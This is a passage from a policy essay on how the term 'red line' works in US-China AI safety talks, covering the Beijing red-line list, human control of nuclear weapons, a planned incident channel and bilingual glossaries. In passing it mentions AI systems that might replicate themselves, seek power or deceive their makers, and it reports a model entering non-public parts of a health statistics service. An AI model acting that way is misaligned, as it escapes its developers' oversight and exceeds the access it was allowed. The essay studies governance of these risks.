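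The term's familiarity probably made the proposal quicker to explain, since nobody had to invent a Chinese name for it. There is no good evidence that this familiarity changed an official's mind. Such evidence could come from a participant's account of the drafting or a Chinese policy document that cited the Beijing list. Zhang Ya-Qin said that governments had used IDAIS statements as a reference, but he did not name such a document.

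### Did it cause confusion?

The organisers' reports and the press coverage contain no case of an official or scientist misunderstanding an IDAIS statement because of the term "red line". But several misunderstandings are plausible, and the evidence for each differs.

People might take the Beijing list as settled, because a "line" sounds like something that already exists. The Financial Times article *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* reported that the scientists "identified" red lines, which could suggest that they had found limits rather than proposed them. The Venice statement called the lines "defined", and Fudan's researchers announced that AI had "surpassed" one of them. These are overstatements, but they don't prove that anyone was misled. All three appeared in English, so Chinese habits are not needed to explain them.

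Some signatories did not consider the Beijing list final. In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng adds "human redlines" to the AI ones and asks whether human control could itself cause a catastrophe. The Beijing list restricts AI systems and does not address that possibility.

The term's meaning has also varied between speakers. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, described red lines as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community", according to Concordia AI's transcript. In the Beijing statement, a red line is a limit on an AI system. A model that can copy itself but runs only on a sealed machine in a secure laboratory might breach the Beijing rule, yet most governments would probably tolerate the risk. Tse spoke in English to an international audience and also called for concrete definitions, continuous testing and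 agreed responses. The speech shows that the term is loose, but there is no sign that this confused anyone.

A Chinese reader might also assume that the state has to draw the line, as it does for farmland. The Oxfordshire translation uses a rule-making verb and refers to regulators' approval, which would support that assumption. The assumption would be largely correct, because the scientists wanted governments to enforce the limits.

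The analogy with administrative red lines is less helpful when the state is developing the AI. A government that sets a red line for companies can exempt its own military laboratories, whereas a county cannot exempt itself from its farmland quota. An international ban has to cover those laboratories too. Readers used to domestic red lines might plausibly overlook this, though there is no documented evidence that they do.

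The same is true of confusion with content rules or diplomatic threats. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports China's argument that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. But that suspicion would remain even if the scientists had used another term for their limits.

Gu's article, which avoids the term, contains the most obvious misdescription in the coverage. It presents the Beijing proposal as a way to prevent people from misusing AI, but at least three of the proposal's five clauses are about what an AI system might do by itself, namely replicate, seek power and deceive its makers.

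### What governments agreed without the term

In November 2024, Biden and Xi committed to human control of nuclear weapons. The official accounts did not call this commitment a red line, but the Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, has since done so. In an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun wrote that the two presidents' understanding "drew a clear red line" for military AI. The description is reasonable, since the commitment is about a decision that AI must not make.

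The limit is also narrow, since AI could still analyse radar signals, suggest targets or advise a president. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, because AI might bring benefits there as well as risks. Sun would rather divide nuclear systems into separate steps, assess the risk at each one, and look for red lines that both countries can accept. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the 2024 principle an important point of agreement, according to AsiaOne, but saw signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into nuclear systems.

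Two countries could both keep the promise and still rely on AI to very different degrees. Suppose an AI system in one country reports an incoming attack and recommends a response, and a commander has ten minutes to examine the radar data. In the other country, the commander sees only the recommendation and has twenty seconds to approve it. A person decides in both cases, but the second commander has almost no basis for disagreeing.

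In September 2026, Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University, called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published her own proposals that month. Both had taken part in a Track II dialogue that Brookings and the Tsinghua centre have held since 2019.

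According to AsiaOne, Jiang also proposed explicit red lines that would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

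The two proposals for nuclear command systems are similar in substance, although AsiaOne describes one as a red line and the other as a rule about human authority. Both would forbid an AI system from launching an attack on its own. As AsiaOne reports them, neither would stop a general from ordering one. Sisson's wording has the advantage of naming who may decide. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September.

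The US and Chinese governments' own talks have produced a procedure but no new limit. They met officially on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but not again before Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the dialogue. The first session took place during trade consultations that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

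After the Washington summit later that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. It does not mention red lines. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese statement as light on details. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy had written the day before, in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

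The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term instead of "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

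The American and Chinese terms differ, which could affect what the agreement covers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving each country's "SI models". If "super intelligence" means systems that surpass people, an ordinary coding agent that shut down a power station might fall outside the American term but inside the Chinese one.

Bessent gave more detail about the American agenda at a gala in New York on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover assessing advanced models before deployment and maintaining human oversight. Both subjects are close to what the IDAIS scientists wanted, and both can be discussed without the term "red line". But China's public summary did not list them, so they were American expectations rather than agreed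 terms.

The date of the next session was also unclear. When a reporter asked about it on 8 October, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). By 17 November neither government had announced a separate date.

The incident channel needs a threshold more than a red line. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that the countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, though the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a model did this to a Chinese service, American officials could not determine from the public statements whether to alert Beijing.

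In an essay on the dialogue, Xiao argues that the main obstacles are "less technical than political" and recommends that governments avoid new sanctions just before a meeting and protect researchers who take part in exchanges. If Xiao is right about the obstacles, the choice between "red line" and another term matters little compared with relations between the two countries.

### How to set the same limit in both languages

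Bilingual glossaries are the most direct remedy for inconsistent translation. A glossary can set one Chinese equivalent for each English term, which would have prevented the three versions of "safety case" in the Venice statement. The Brookings and Tsinghua participants have worked on glossaries, and each side released three reports on AI terminology over 14 rounds of talks.

Equivalents are not enough when the concept itself is vague. Everybody already translates "red line" as 红线, but they can still disagree about whether it means a risk, an ability or an act. Negotiators would also need to agree on definitions, perhaps along these lines (the definitions are illustrative):

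| English | Chinese | Illustrative definition |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | 红线 | An act or ability that every party forbids, including to its own government |
| Early-warning threshold | 预警阈值 | A test result that requires stricter checks but does not ban the system |
| Reportable incident | 应通报事件 | An unauthorised action by an AI system in the other country's critical infrastructure, whether or not it causes damage |
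| Meaningful human control | 有意义的人类控制 | A person can examine the evidence, has time to consider it and can refuse |

The last definition would exclude the commander who has twenty seconds and only a recommendation. It would not settle harder cases, such as a commander who has two minutes and an AI-written summary. Negotiators could agree on a minimum time and a list of evidence the person must see, but compliance would be difficult to check because both countries keep the details of their nuclear procedures secret.

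Governments can also make a limit clearer by listing forbidden acts instead of relying on the term "red line". Xiao proposes that the two governments explore voluntary "negative lists" (负面清单) of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI, along with a list of the kinds of infrastructure they should protect. An official could apply a list that names attacks on hospital networks more easily than a general promise to respect red lines. Because the lists would be voluntary, the governments would still need a way to deal with breaches.

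Drafters also need to say which language version is authoritative. The Chinese translation of Xiao's essay is marked as for reference only, so the English prevails where the two differ. China would be unlikely to accept English as the only authoritative text of a treaty. If both versions had equal force, a difference such as the one between "regulators' satisfaction" and "regulators' approval" in the Oxfordshire statement could become a dispute about whether a company needs a licence. A second translator who translated the Chinese back into English before publication would probably catch most of these differences, including those in the London statement's numbers.

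Agreed wording would not ensure that the two governments talk during a crisis. Jiang has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, but the two armed forces already have a crisis line, and Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon incident" in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, explains that Chinese officials do not want to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. An AI system that attacked a command network could leave the other government only minutes to respond.
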